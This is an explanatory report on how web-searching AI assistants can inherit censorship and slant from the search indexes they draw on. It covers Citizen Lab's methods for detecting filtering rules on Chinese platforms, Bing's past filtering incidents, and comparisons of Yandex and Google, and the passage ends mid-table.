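# How AI assistants with web search inherit the censorship and slant of local sources

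## How an assistant with web search chooses its sources

A search-grounded assistant is a chatbot, or an AI summary above a list of links, that retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and without search it has no information about later events. This is why ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all search the web.

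When an assistant searches the web, its answer depends on a search index, the stored collection of pages that a search engine can return. Some governments order search engines to remove pages from their results. Some also own newspapers and prosecute reporters, which determines much of what is published in a given language. Someone using an ordinary search engine may notice that nine out of ten links come from the same state news agency. An assistant instead gives a few paragraphs of fluent prose with some links, and nothing in the text shows that pages are missing.

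### Filtering, slant and data voids

Filtering is the removal of pages, sites or whole result lists under a rule, usually a legal or political one. Slant is bias in the pages that remain. It comes from who publishes on a subject and under what pressure, and it can be severe even on a search engine that removes nothing. Government funding alone does not produce slant. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, classifies the BBC as state-funded but editorially free, and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as state-controlled because its editorial line represents the government's agenda.

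A data void is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so the results fill with whatever has been published. Queries about a rumour that is a few hours old can be data voids, as can queries about a local scandal in a language with few newsrooms. Filtering can also create a data void. If a filter removes the independent reports of a protest, a query about the protest returns the police statement and its reprints.

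Inherited filtering occurs when an assistant searches a filtered index and its answer has gaps that the assistant's own rules didn't cause. The company behind the assistant may have no policy on the subject and may not know that anything is missing.

An assistant's answers can also look filtered because of the model itself. Its developers may have trained or instructed it to refuse a subject or steer away from it, whatever the search returns, or it may have picked up a slant from its training text. Turning search off roughly separates these causes from filtering inherited from sources, because only the inherited filtering disappears. The separation is rough because the model also writes the queries and chooses among the results, so a slant from training can affect which pages it finds.

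### Whether to search at all

Assistants do not search for every question. Google describes a sequence typical of the industry in its guide for developers who connect Gemini to Google Search. The model determines from the prompt whether a search could improve the answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, runs them, and drafts a reply with citations.

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent guide for Claude, gives the most explicit criteria for when to search. Claude searches for recent events, current prices, facts about people or organisations that may have changed, and anything the user asks it to look up. It answers directly on established facts, mathematics, creative writing and small talk. Developers can use written instructions to encourage Claude to search more or less often. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, the model also decides whether to search by default, though a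 developer can force a search.

Assistants sometimes fail to search when they should. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and it replied, "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in between, so the researchers blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). They add that AI companies do not disclose how those decisions are made.

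Inherited filtering can only affect an answer if the assistant searched for it. By Anthropic's criteria, a question about a massacre decades ago probably counts as established fact, so Claude would answer from training. It would search the web for a question about last week's arrests. The same assistant may therefore speak candidly about a country's past but say little about current events there, even though its own rules haven't changed. The language of the question may also affect whether an assistant searches, and researchers have measured how often assistants do so for questions in different languages.

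### From the question to the query

An assistant seldom sends the user's own words to the search engine. OpenAI explains on its help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* that ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, reads the first results, and may then send narrower queries. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on drugs that target CCR8, a protein of interest in cancer treatment. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for a conference presentation on one compound.

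A locale signal is any information that indicates which language or country to search for. The first of these signals take effect when the assistant writes the query, before any search engine is involved. ChatGPT estimates the user's general location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. It may add that location to the query, so that "restaurants near me" becomes "top restaurants San Francisco". If the user has turned on memory, it can also add saved facts about where they live. OpenAI warns that a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, may change the location estimate.

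The language of the search query probably matters more for political subjects than the user's city does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let the model word the query, so the model also chooses its language, which may differ from the user's. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, one participant asked GPT-5.5 in Japanese about the latest news without setting a location. According to the model's output, it searched for "latest news" in English, and the results came largely from British, Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Nigerian sites. This was a single run, and models' descriptions of their own searches are not always accurate.

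Searching in the user's language and searching in English both have drawbacks. If one government controls most Persian news sites, searching in English for a Persian speaker avoids those sites but also misses local reporters who write only in Persian. Word choice has a similar effect within one language. A query that uses a government's own name for a war will tend to match pages that use the same name, and those pages tend to favor that government's view.

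### Which index, and which country's version of it

Most of the filtering happens at this step, which is also the one providers disclose least about. According to FDD, Gemini uses Google's own index and Claude uses Brave Search.

It is harder to tell which search engines OpenAI uses. When the company launched ChatGPT Search in 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that it relied on other search engines, including Bing, and the developer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog a help page in which OpenAI named Bing as an example of its providers. OpenAI still names Bing in *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, which covers the workspaces it sells to companies and universities. Healthcare workspaces do not use Bing, according to the same page, so at least one version of ChatGPT gets its pages elsewhere. For ordinary accounts, OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "sometimes partners with other search providers".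 It also asks site owners to allow its crawler, OAI-SearchBot, if they want to appear in results, which suggests that it keeps its own index. The company's developer guide does not name any index. FDD's researchers, who believe OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google in the past, call it "less forthcoming" than the others.

Jordi Ribas, who heads search at Microsoft, wrote in February 2026 that the company's grounding, its term for supplying a model with search results, "powers nearly every major AI assistant in the market". *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web*, where he made the claim, doesn't list those assistants. The claim is hard to reconcile with Claude using Brave and Gemini using Google, unless these products draw on more than one index. Microsoft's *Web search tool* confirms that the company's own tools for building AI agents run on Bing, so the claim is at least partly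 true. If even half of the rest is true, Bing's decisions to remove content could affect people who have never used Bing.

A search engine returns different results in different places. Bing divides the world into markets, each pairing a language with a country, such as en-US. In *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, Microsoft defines the market setting as the place "where the results come from" and urges developers always to specify it. If a developer names a market Bing does not have, Bing substitutes a "best fit" from an internal mapping that may change. A search engine can limit a country's removal rules to that country's market, so the market setting may determine whether an assistant inherits them.

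Microsoft's *Market and language codes used by Bing Web Search API* lists 38 markets, including China in Chinese and Russia in Russian. It has none for Iran, Vietnam or Ukraine, so the "best fit" for a developer with users in Hanoi could not be a Vietnamese market. Persian is missing even from the longer list of interface languages. India, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each have only an English-language market. Microsoft retired the service in August 2025, so the list may not describe Bing today. Microsoft advertises coverage of more than 100 languages and markets for Web IQ, its newer search service for AI agents.

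Requesting results for a specific market did not always work, either. In *Why isn't mkt working in bing search api?*, Jin (2024) described asking the same retired service for Japanese results and receiving results for China, where Jin lived. A Microsoft employee suspected mistakes in Jin's code, and the thread ended without a confirmed cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic let developers set a location but offer no field for language. It is less clear what happens when a developer sets no location. The developer who opened the forum thread about the United States had set none, but the model still received the sentence "The user is in an estimated location of United States." A reply called this expected behaviour. The developer removed the sentence by sending an otherwise empty location setting. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for its newer Agents API says instead that the search receives no location if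 the field is blank. Google lets customers of its cloud service tailor results to a latitude and longitude.

| Search tool | Place | Language | If the developer sets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Country, region, city, time zone | No field | United States, by one developer's report |
| OpenAI, Agents API | Country, region, city, time zone | No field | No location goes to the search |
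| Anthropic | Country, region, city, time zone; an unsupported country code causes an error | No field | Not stated |
| Google, Gemini API | None listed (coordinates on Google Cloud) | None listed | Not stated |
| Microsoft, Grounding with Bing | Market, such as en-US | Part of the market code | Not stated |

Microsoft also has a separate language setting, which it describes inconsistently. In its guide to the Bing tools, Microsoft says the setting applies only to the text of the user interface, but in an overview of the same tools, it describes the setting as the language of the search results. A developer who trusts the overview may choose French expecting French pages and change only the interface text.

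An auditor in Berlin who tests an assistant for inherited filtering and leaves the location blank may get the results an American would see. The consumer app, which reads the IP address, may give the same auditor German results.

### Ranking and reading

The search engine finds far more matching pages than the model will read. Bing returns 5 results to an agent by default and 50 at most, so ranking largely determines which pages the model reads. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks by multiple factors meant to surface relevant and reliable information. Ranking can introduce slant because a state news agency publishes quickly and often, and dozens of other sites reprint its stories, which can easily fill five results. Ranking may also reflect query-language preference, the tendency of a retriever or a model to favour pages written in the language of the question.

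Some newer tools narrow the material further before the model reads any of it. Microsoft's Web IQ returns ranked passages instead of a list of links, so the service chooses the paragraphs as well as the pages. With recent Claude models, Anthropic's search tool lets the model write a short program that first discards irrelevant results. Anthropic calls this dynamic filtering. The program filters by relevance, not on legal or political grounds, but it can still drop a dissenting page that looks off-topic. Developers can also choose to leave the raw search results out of the response they receive, in which case their logs will not include the results the program discarded.

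OpenAI's reasoning models can then open a page and search within it, if the site allows access. FDD's researchers point out that many Western news publishers block AI crawlers or charge for access, while state outlets stay open. This tilts what the models can read toward state outlets, even without censorship. A developer can also restrict the tool to saved copies of pages, which may preserve articles that a government has since had taken down but may miss the latest reports.

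Developers can also restrict which websites an assistant searches. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 websites that a search may use, or up to 100 that it may not, and Anthropic has a similar control. A company that blocks a site this way is filtering its assistant directly, and at least knows it is doing so.

### Writing and citing

The model then writes an answer from what it has read, but Microsoft cautions developers that it may ignore some of the results Bing returns. Any slant the model picked up in training can affect the answer again at this step, because the model chooses which page to treat as the main account and which to reduce to "critics say".

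An answer's citations show only part of how the assistant chose its sources. OpenAI lets developers request the full list of pages the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages the answer cites. Microsoft doesn't give developers or users the raw results, only links to the websites used in the answer and a link that repeats the search on Bing. The Bing link in Microsoft's example includes the search words but doesn't specify a market, so a reader who opens it in another country may get different results from the ones the assistant got.

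Even a complete list of the pages an assistant consulted includes only those the search index returned. An answer can cite every source accurately and still mislead, because its citations don't show which pages were missing.

### An illustration with 20 pages

Suppose there are 20 relevant pages about a policy, 8 of which criticize the government, and the assistant reads 5 of the 20 at random. On average, it will read 5 × 8/20 = 2 critical pages. There are 792 ways to pick 5 of the 12 uncritical pages and 15,504 ways to pick 5 of all 20, so the chance that it reads no critical pages is 792/15,504, or 5.1%.

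Now suppose a filter removes 7 of the 8 critical pages, which leaves 13 pages in the index. The assistant then reads an average of 5 × 1/13 = 0.38 critical pages. In 61.5% of runs (792/1,287) it reads none, and all five pages agree. This looks like consensus to both the model and the user, and the sentence "sources agree that the policy succeeded" accurately describes what the assistant read. Five agreeing pages are about twelve times as likely with the filter as without it, so on a contested subject this agreement should raise some suspicion about the index.

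Reading more pages helps only partly. If the assistant reads 10 of the 13 remaining pages, it misses the single critical one 23% of the time. If it reads all 13, it finds one critical page and twelve others, when the true balance was eight to twelve. Anthropic's guide says comparative research can take ten or more searches, but ten searches of one filtered index cannot recover the seven missing pages.

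Slanted coverage can produce the same result without a filter. If reporters were too frightened to write and only 1 of the 20 pages was critical to begin with, the assistant would read five uncritical pages 75% of the time. A user could not tell from the answer which had happened. The two cases need different fixes, because another index might return the seven filtered pages but could not return articles that were never written.

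Real assistants do not read pages at random, so ranking can make a filter's effect larger or smaller than in the example. If the critical pages come from large international outlets, they would normally rank near the top, and a filter aimed at those outlets removes more of the criticism the assistant would have read. If state agencies already hold the top five places, the assistant may read no critical page even from the unfiltered index, in which case the filter changes nothing the user would see.

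## Tests that detect censorship rules in search engines

The 20-page example specified how many pages were missing, but researchers who study real search engines don't have that number. They have to infer the rules by sending queries and studying the results. An empty results page is ambiguous, because either the engine removed everything or nobody wrote about the subject.

*Missing Links* (2023), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes a way around this problem. The researchers tested eight platforms that people in China can reach: the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Microsoft Bing, the question-and-answer site Baidu Zhidao, the social networks Weibo, Douyin and Bilibili, and the shopping site Jingdong. They tested Bing through a connection in China and the other seven from Toronto.

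### Queries that should never come back empty

Weibo displays a notice when it censors a search, and Bilibili returns a distinctive error code that ordinary users don't see. Bing, Baidu, Baidu Zhidao and Sogou give no such reliable signal, so the researchers wrote queries they call truisms, which are certain in practice to return results unless a filter blocks them.

On Bing, the truism for Xi Jinping's name was "microsoft | 习近平", where the bar means "or". Many pages contain the word "microsoft", so the search should always return results. If it returns none, the name has triggered a rule. On Baidu Zhidao, the researchers used "the -(习近平)", which asks for posts that contain "the" but not Xi's name. Baidu Zhidao's filter still reacted to the name because it scanned the query for forbidden text and ignored the minus sign. Bing's filter took account of the minus sign, so Bing needed the "or"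 version.

Truisms also work on text that matches no web page. A sentence copied from a news article often has no matches even without censorship, but a search for "microsoft or this sentence" should always have some. The researchers could therefore test long texts, a few dozen Chinese characters at a time, without first guessing which words were sensitive. Citizen Lab's own 2008 study had used 60 hand-picked keywords and could not tell a censored query from one with no matches.

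The method can still produce false alarms. Some platforms occasionally returned nothing for a harmless truism and then returned results on the next try. The researchers therefore tested each suspected rule two more times over about three hours before counting it.

### Blocking everything or allowing only approved sites

Citizen Lab calls it hard censorship when a query returns no results, and soft censorship when it returns results only from approved sources. On the three web search engines, the approved sources were mostly Chinese government sites and state-approved news outlets. On Weibo and Douyin, they were verified accounts.

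To detect soft censorship, the researchers restricted the truism to a site that was unlikely to be on any approved list. For Bing they searched for "site:microsoft.com (microsoft | 习近平)". Microsoft's website has plenty of pages that mention Microsoft, so if this search returns nothing while the unrestricted truism returns results, Bing is showing only approved sites for that name.

In October 2022 the researchers tested the names of 18,863 notable people, drawn from Wikipedia, and found 1,054 that at least one platform censored. The web search engines rarely blocked a name completely. Baidu and Sogou both blocked the same two names, those of Xi's daughter Xi Mingze and the martial artist Xu Xiaodong, and Bing blocked none. The researchers suggest that companies prefer soft censorship because a user who gets no results may try another platform.

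Soft censorship is probably also the worse kind for an AI assistant to inherit. An assistant that gets no results can search again or tell the user it found nothing. If it gets ten pages from state media, it can summarise them, and the answer will look well sourced.

The researchers also reconstructed the approved lists. They took 83 names that all three engines soft-censored, collected the 326 websites that appeared in results for those names, and tested every site against every name. Bing used one list of 92 sites, 82 of them news sites, for all 83 names. Baidu and Sogou switched between lists depending on the name, but more sensitive names did not get shorter lists.

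| Search engine | Names censored, of 18,863 | Sites on each approved list | Who got filtered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 219 | 70 or 301 | All users |
| Bing | 189 | 92 | Users in mainland China |
| Sogou | 282 | 13, 24, 59 or 67 | All users |

The last column comes from Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China*, a set of questions and answers about the study. In 2023, an assistant in Canada would have received filtered results if it searched Baidu but not if it searched Bing. Baidu's index is therefore a likely source of inherited filtering anywhere in the world, including in Baidu's own AI summaries.

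### Finding the words responsible

When a search engine censors a text, a program finds the words responsible by repeated halving. It cuts off the second half and tests what remains. If that still triggers the filter, the program cuts again, and if not, it puts some of the text back. For a text of 50 characters, the program needs about six queries to find the last character of a trigger word, and it then finds the first character similarly. If the word triggers the filter by itself, the rule is complete. Otherwise, the program searches the earlier part of the text for another word that the rule requires.

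Many rules apply only to a combination of words. Sogou, for example, soft-censored queries that contained "Musk", "Ukraine" and "Starlink" together. Other rules are so crude that they catch unrelated subjects. In 2022, Weibo was censoring the English word "potato" because it contains "pot". A journalist noticed this after Xi Jinping and Justin Trudeau argued in public, and the censorship seemed political because "little potato" is a Chinese nickname for Trudeau. Researchers can easily mistake a drug rule for a political one if they don't isolate the trigger.

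In February 2023 the researchers applied the method to 505,903 keywords from censorship lists that earlier studies had found in other Chinese products. They found 60,774 distinct rules across seven platforms, excluding Douyin, which blocked the testing. The total covers political rules but also many about pornography, drugs, gambling and fraud. It is probably too low, because the lists may miss terms that only one company censors.

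To catch newer rules, the researchers began testing articles from 16 news feeds on January 1, 2023. By April 2 they had found another 4,438 rules on Sogou and 1,493 on Baidu. One of Baidu's rules blocked all results for queries that combined "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping". The International Criminal Court had issued its warrant for Vladimir Putin on March 17, so Baidu must have added the rule within weeks. An audit that tests an assistant only on old topics, such as Tiananmen, would miss rules like this one.

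### Why Bing's rules affected more political results

Baidu had more rules than Bing, but Bing's political rules were broader. The researchers found 559 soft-censorship rules on Baidu that contained the character 习, Xi Jinping's surname. Many were puns on his name or insults. Bing had a single rule that covered every query containing the character, including many that Baidu left alone. Bing even soft-censored the name of an actress, Xi Xue.

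To compare the engines, the researchers gave each rule an impact score by searching for its keywords on Bing from Canada, where they knew of no Chinese political filtering of results, and counting the matching pages. Sogou had the highest total score of the three, followed by Baidu and then, slightly lower, Bing. Bing scored higher than Baidu for political and religious subjects but lower for pornography, illicit goods and other crime.

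The scores are a rough guide because they count web pages rather than searches. The character 习 also appears in 学习, the word for studying, so if the page counts included such words, Bing's political score included many pages about studying. The rule may also have had exceptions, since the researchers found that the characters around a forbidden word sometimes changed whether Bing censored it. The finding that Bing's rule was broader than Baidu's is more reliable than any estimate of how much broader it was.

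All of these tests look for rules that depend on the query, so they do not detect posts that a platform deleted before anyone searched, articles that writers were too afraid to publish, or sites that foreign visitors cannot open. Of the Chinese websites in the researchers' sample, 59 (17.5%) failed to load normally from Toronto. A search company that crawls the web from outside China may lack those sites even if it filters nothing.

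### Chinese-language searches outside China

Search filters can affect users of AI assistants outside the countries that demand them. In February 2014, GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship, reported that Bing was filtering results for people in the United States. The group compared the international and Chinese versions of Bing from inside and outside China.

Searches from the United States gave uneven results. A search in Chinese for FreeWeibo, GreatFire's site for reading censored Weibo posts, did not return the site's home page on either version of Bing, while Google listed it first. A search for FreeGate, a tool for getting around censorship, returned normal results on the international version and nothing on the Chinese one. Searches for "June 4th incident" looked normal on both. The FreeGate result suggests that in 2014 choosing the Chinese version could be enough to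 apply a Chinese rule, even to a user in America. By 2023, according to Citizen Lab, Bing's filtering of results depended on the user being in mainland China. It isn't clear whether the chosen version or the user's location would matter today for a developer who requests Bing's China market from a server abroad.

AFP's *Microsoft denies Chinese-language Bing search censorship* (2014) reports that Microsoft denied censoring anyone outside China. Stefan Weitz, then a senior director of Bing, blamed a removal notice that Bing had shown to the wrong users. Microsoft said the notice appeared when Bing removed things such as spam or images of abuse. AFP then searched Bing for Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned writer who had won the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize. In English, Bing returned the Norwegian Nobel Committee, the New York Times, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Wikipedia. In Chinese, six of the top ten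 results were government or state media pages that carried the same long attack on Liu.

Quartz made a similar comparison that month. It searched for Liu's name in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and changed the location of the search.

| Location | First page of Bing results for 刘晓波 |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | Liu's Wikipedia article, entries from the censored encyclopedia Baike, and two hostile articles |
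| Taiwan | Wikipedia and Baike, then a mixture that ranged from a "Save Liu Xiaobo" blog to an attack by the state news agency Xinhua |
| Hong Kong | Several Wikipedia pages, a Facebook link and local news about demonstrations |
| Elsewhere | Wikipedia, with every other result from censored mainland sites and half the links leading to one article against Liu |

The query was identical each time, so language alone cannot explain the differences. A Chinese reader in Paris saw a more official account of Liu than a reader in Hong Kong did, presumably because Bing ranked local sites higher in Hong Kong. In most of the world, Bing may have treated simplified Chinese as a sign that the user wanted mainland pages.

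Blocking in China can also lower the ranking of foreign sites in searches made elsewhere, which looks more like slant than filtering. MacKinnon (2014), in *Where is Microsoft Bing's transparency report?*, called this "second hand censorship". Search engines rank pages partly by how many other sites link to them and how many people click on them. Hundreds of millions of people in China could click on mainland sites but not on the foreign sites their government blocked, so an algorithm with no political rule would still push the foreign sites down. When MacKinnon searched Bing for the Dalai Lama from Washington in simplified characters, the links came mainly from the mainland. In traditional characters, which are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong, they came almost entirely from elsewhere. Google's simplified results included foreign and exile sites near the top, so MacKinnon thought Google had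 found a way to correct for the imbalance.

GreatFire drew a different conclusion from the same contrast. In *Setting Bing's Broken Record Straight*, it pointed out that many of the sites Bing returned for searches in traditional characters also had versions in simplified characters. Since Bing could find these organisations, GreatFire thought their absence from the simplified results looked deliberate, but accepted that the algorithm might be part of the problem.

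MacKinnon's explanation fits the Liu and Dalai Lama searches better, because a political filter would probably not have left Liu's Wikipedia article on the first page. But it does not explain the FreeWeibo result. GreatFire had also limited a search to FreeWeibo's own website, where no popular mainland sites could push the home page down, and the home page was still missing. Something had removed it, although the test cannot show whether the reason was political.

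This difference matters less for an assistant than it did for Microsoft's critics, because a model that reads the first five results for Liu's name will mostly read the attack on him either way.

A month later, on March 19, GreatFire published a larger study by the researcher Xia Chu (The Next Web, *New research claims that Microsoft's Bing censors heavily within China*, 2014). Xia sent more than 30,000 queries to Bing from inside and outside China and compared the results. According to GreatFire's *Bing Bests Baidu Censorship*, Bing blocked all results for 139 terms in China and never showed 329 websites and 1,593 individual pages there. The blocked sites included the entire Japanese, French, German, Dutch and Swedish Wikipedias. They also included the blog of He Weifang, a law professor in Beijing, although its Chinese host and Baidu both left it available.

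Microsoft restored the five Wikipedias after GreatFire contacted it, but the other 324 site-level blocks were still in place when the study came out. Unlike soft censorship, these blocks applied regardless of the query's wording, so an assistant could not have recovered the pages by rewording the query.

### Missing suggestions in North America

Citizen Lab studied the question of borders again with a more careful design. In *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, Knockel and Ruan (2022) tested Bing's autosuggestions, the searches it suggests as a user types. They collected 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from Wikipedia articles with at least 1,000 views in September 2021. Between December 10 and 17, 2021, they typed each name into Bing in three ways: without its last letter, in full, and in full followed by a space.

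If none of the three produced a suggestion containing the name, the name might be censored or merely obscure. The researchers therefore checked Bing's search statistics and counted a name as censored only if people in that region had searched for it at least 35 times in six months. They chose this threshold by judgement, because names above it tended to fall into recognisable groups, while names below it often did not.

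For users in the United States with English settings, 32 of the names in Chinese characters met this test, and 30 of those were politically sensitive in China. Of 120 randomly chosen, equally popular names that Bing did suggest, 11 were politically sensitive. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance is about 3 in 10<sup>20</sup>. The most searched of the censored names was Zhang Gaoli, a former vice premier whom the tennis player Peng Shuai had accused of sexual assault a month earlier.

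The evidence from names in English letters was weaker at first. Bing withheld suggestions for 641 of them, mostly people connected with pornography, and only 11 were sensitive in China. A comparison with 120 uncensored names was inconclusive (p = 0.41). Bing might also have been bad at suggesting Chinese names, so the researchers then compared only names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters. All 8 censored pinyin names were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones. If Bing had dropped 8 of these 128 names at random, all 8 would have been sensitive about once in 900,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even allowing for the several tests the researchers ran.

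The cause is harder to establish. Across 41 combinations of region and language, Bing's suggestions for the United States closely resembled those for China, so the two probably shared some data. Suggestions depend on past searches, so dissidents' names may be missing because Chinese users avoid searching for them, but those users have no reason to avoid Xi Jinping's name, which was also missing. Knockel and Ruan found no direct evidence that Microsoft was trying to please the Chinese government, and the censored names changed over time in a way that looked more like a fault in a complicated system.

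Microsoft replied on May 17, 2022 that it had corrected a misconfiguration that kept valid suggestions from appearing, and that it could not reproduce some of the December findings. The next day the researchers typed all 366 possible dates into Bing. With United States settings, "june fourth", the date of the Tiananmen massacre, was the only one for which Bing offered no suggestions. If a random fault had affected a single date, the chance of it being June 4 would have been 1 in 366. Microsoft's correction evidently had not fixed the whole problem.

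Filtering suggestions does not remove any pages from search results, and an assistant that writes its own queries probably never receives suggestions. Still, the study shows that Chinese political filtering reached American users of a product that no Chinese law required Microsoft to filter. It also found the same filtering in DuckDuckGo, another company's search engine that gets data from Bing. DuckDuckGo offered no suggestions for "xi" followed by a space. When the researchers set it to the United States or Canada, its suggestions appeared to match Bing's for that country, including the gaps.

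### How other search engines inherited the "tank man" gap

A clearer case of inheritance occurred six months before the December tests, on June 4, 2021, the anniversary of the massacre. Bing returned no images that day for "tank man", the unidentified man who stood in front of a column of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Citing The Guardian, Futurism listed the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Singapore and Switzerland among the countries affected. Google still returned the photograph. Microsoft blamed "an accidental human error", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Famed Tiananmen Tank Man photo vanishes from Bing search engine* (2021), but its statement did not describe the error.

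In *Bing censors tank man*, a report for Vice's technology site Motherboard, Cox verified that image searches on Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which both use Bing, had the same gap. A Reuters story published by SBS, *Tiananmen 'tank man' images vanish on Bing search engine* (2021), described similar problems at smaller search engines that license Microsoft's results, such as DuckDuckGo, and added that they expected a fix soon. DuckDuckGo told a journalist that it was affected because it relied on Bing for images, according to The Post Millennial's *Microsoft censors image search results for Tiananmen Square tank man*.

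*Il Rivoltoso Sconosciuto* (Le Alternative, 2021), an Italian article about the incident, reports that Brave Search was also affected. Brave was still in testing and did not yet have its own image index. Google and Yandex, a Russian search engine, did not have the problem. The gap appeared in the engines that used Bing's images but not in those with their own, which is strong evidence that it came from Bing. A supplier's filter can be hard to anticipate, since anyone who chose Brave in 2021 to avoid Bing would still have received Bing's gap in image searches. FDD names Brave as Claude's search source.

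Bing's index still contained the photographs. Gizmodo found that a web search for "Tank Man" still worked on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and showed thumbnails of the picture. An image search for "Tank Man Tiananmen Square" returned many images on Bing and DuckDuckGo, but only 17 on Yahoo. The fault therefore affected only image and video results for the short query.

The Tank Man gap also closed quickly. The Register's *Tiananmen Square Tank Man vanishes from Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, other search engines* (2021) noted that at least one photograph had reappeared on Bing, though not very prominently, just before publication. According to Le Alternative, results were back to normal by Saturday, June 5. DuckDuckGo and Yahoo had inherited the gap from Bing without having a rule of their own, and DuckDuckGo had to wait for Microsoft to fix it.

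This is the closest precedent for an assistant inheriting a search engine's filter, but it is a narrow one. The engines that license Bing's results shared its gaps in images and search suggestions, but assistants mostly read ordinary text results, which kept working on all three engines during the incident.

### From search results to AI answers

None of these studies tested an assistant that searches the web, and the most recent measurements, from spring 2023, are more than three years old. They measured what a search engine returned for an exact query, but an assistant rewrites the user's question. An assistant that expanded "tank man" to "Tank Man Tiananmen Square photograph" would have avoided the 2021 gap, but a longer query is also more likely to contain a forbidden word. For example, a user might ask in Chinese who has led the country since 2012. That question contains no sensitive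 name, but the assistant might trigger the filter by adding Xi's name to the query.

Location is another uncertainty, because an assistant's searches come from a server that may not be in the user's country. The researchers also tested the search engines' public websites, while assistants usually get their results through a separate service for developers, which may not have the same filters.

Even a confirmed gap in the results may not show in the answer, if the model already knows the subject from training.

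Citizen Lab suggested testing chatbots with questions that, like truisms, have certain answers. In its example, the researcher Gary Marcus asked ChatGPT what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have, and ChatGPT replied that it was impossible to predict. Such a question can expose a chatbot's own restrictions, but it doesn't test the search index because the chatbot can answer it without web pages.

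The test for soft censorship might transfer better to AI assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic let developers limit a search to chosen websites, much as the researchers limited Bing to microsoft.com. An auditor could allow only one foreign news site, pick sensitive and harmless subjects that the site has covered equally well, and ask the assistant about each. If the search repeatedly found the harmless articles and never the sensitive ones, a filter in the index would be a likely cause. The auditor would also need to see the model's search queries, because the same pattern would appear if the model left the sensitive names out of them.

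## Side-by-side comparisons of local search engines and their AI answers

GreatFire looked for missing pages by comparing Bing's results from different places. Other researchers have compared results between search engines and between languages. These comparisons can reveal slant as well as filtering, and researchers don't have to guess a filter's rules first. But search engines also differ for ordinary commercial and technical reasons, so someone has to read the pages to judge whether a difference is evidence of slant or filtering.

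### Yandex and Google on Russian politics

Russia suits this kind of comparison because Google and Yandex, the largest Russian search engine, each had roughly half of the market there. Makhortykh, Urman and Wijermars (2022), in *A story of (non)compliance, bias, and conspiracies*, compared the two engines' results for "Smart Voting" just before the September 2021 parliamentary election. Smart Voting was a project of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny that told people which candidate in their district had the best chance of beating the ruling party. A company had registered the phrase as a trademark that July, and on September 3 a Moscow court ordered both search engines to stop using it as a search keyword.

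From September 10 to 20, the researchers' software searched for the phrase up to four times a day through a connection in St Petersburg and collected 731 links from the first pages of results. Yandex had complained that it was unclear what the court wanted, and both engines still returned results for the phrase. But Yandex left out the websites of Navalny's team, apart from one link on September 13, while Google kept returning them. The researchers think Yandex was following a separate law that requires it to drop websites the government has blacklisted.

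About half of the remaining pages were neutral on both engines. Almost all the others on Google supported Smart Voting, while on Yandex critical pages consistently outnumbered supportive ones. Between 20% and 40% of Yandex's links led to blogs, usually by anonymous writers who often promoted the Kremlin's line. Yandex also gave more prominence to conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Smart Voting was a Pentagon project.

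An assistant that searched Yandex that week could not have read the campaign's explanation of itself and would have found mostly hostile opinions instead. The supportive pages in Google's results probably included the campaign's own, so those results aren't a neutral standard either.

The gap between Yandex and Google can also change quickly. After anti-corruption protests across Russia on March 26, 2017, researchers ran nine Russian search terms on both engines for 20 months and examined the top five results. In the first week, the share of results with information about the protests was 23 percentage points lower on Yandex than on Google. The gap averaged 7 points over the remaining months. On Yandex, the top five results for just "demonstrations" never included information about the protests. An assistant is therefore most likely to miss a protest while it is still news, when it also has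 to rely on search.

The same data show why a low overlap between two engines is weak evidence of political bias. Yandex and Google shared only 23% of their web results, but websites that regularly criticised Vladimir Putin made up similar shares of each, 31% on Yandex and 34% on Google. Their news services differed much more, with critical websites making up 26% of results on Yandex News and 49% on Google News. A 2016 law had made large news aggregators liable for linking to outlets not registered with the state regulator. It applied to Yandex News but not to Google News, which had too few Russian visitors.

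These comparisons predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which the filtering became much easier to see. According to DFRLab's *Yandex suppresses Ukraine war information for Russian internet users* (2022), people searching from Russian IP addresses got no links to the BBC, Radio Free Europe or Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. The Berlin research centre ZOiS (2024) reports that in early April 2022, a Yandex image search for Bucha, the Kyiv suburb where Russian troops had killed civilians, returned only pictures of a scenic tourist destination, while Google's results showed the killings.

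### What Yandex returned in Belarus

Yandex's slant also reaches people outside Russia. *Different platforms, different plots?* (Kravets, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2023) studied Belarus, where Yandex had 20% of the search market. In April and May 2020, the researchers searched in Russian for "coronavirus", "coronavirus origin" and "coronavirus biological weapon" from Belarusian IP addresses. They repeated the searches every three days for a month and read the top 20 results of each search, 1,320 in all.

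| Share of results in Belarus | Yandex | Google |
|---|---|---|
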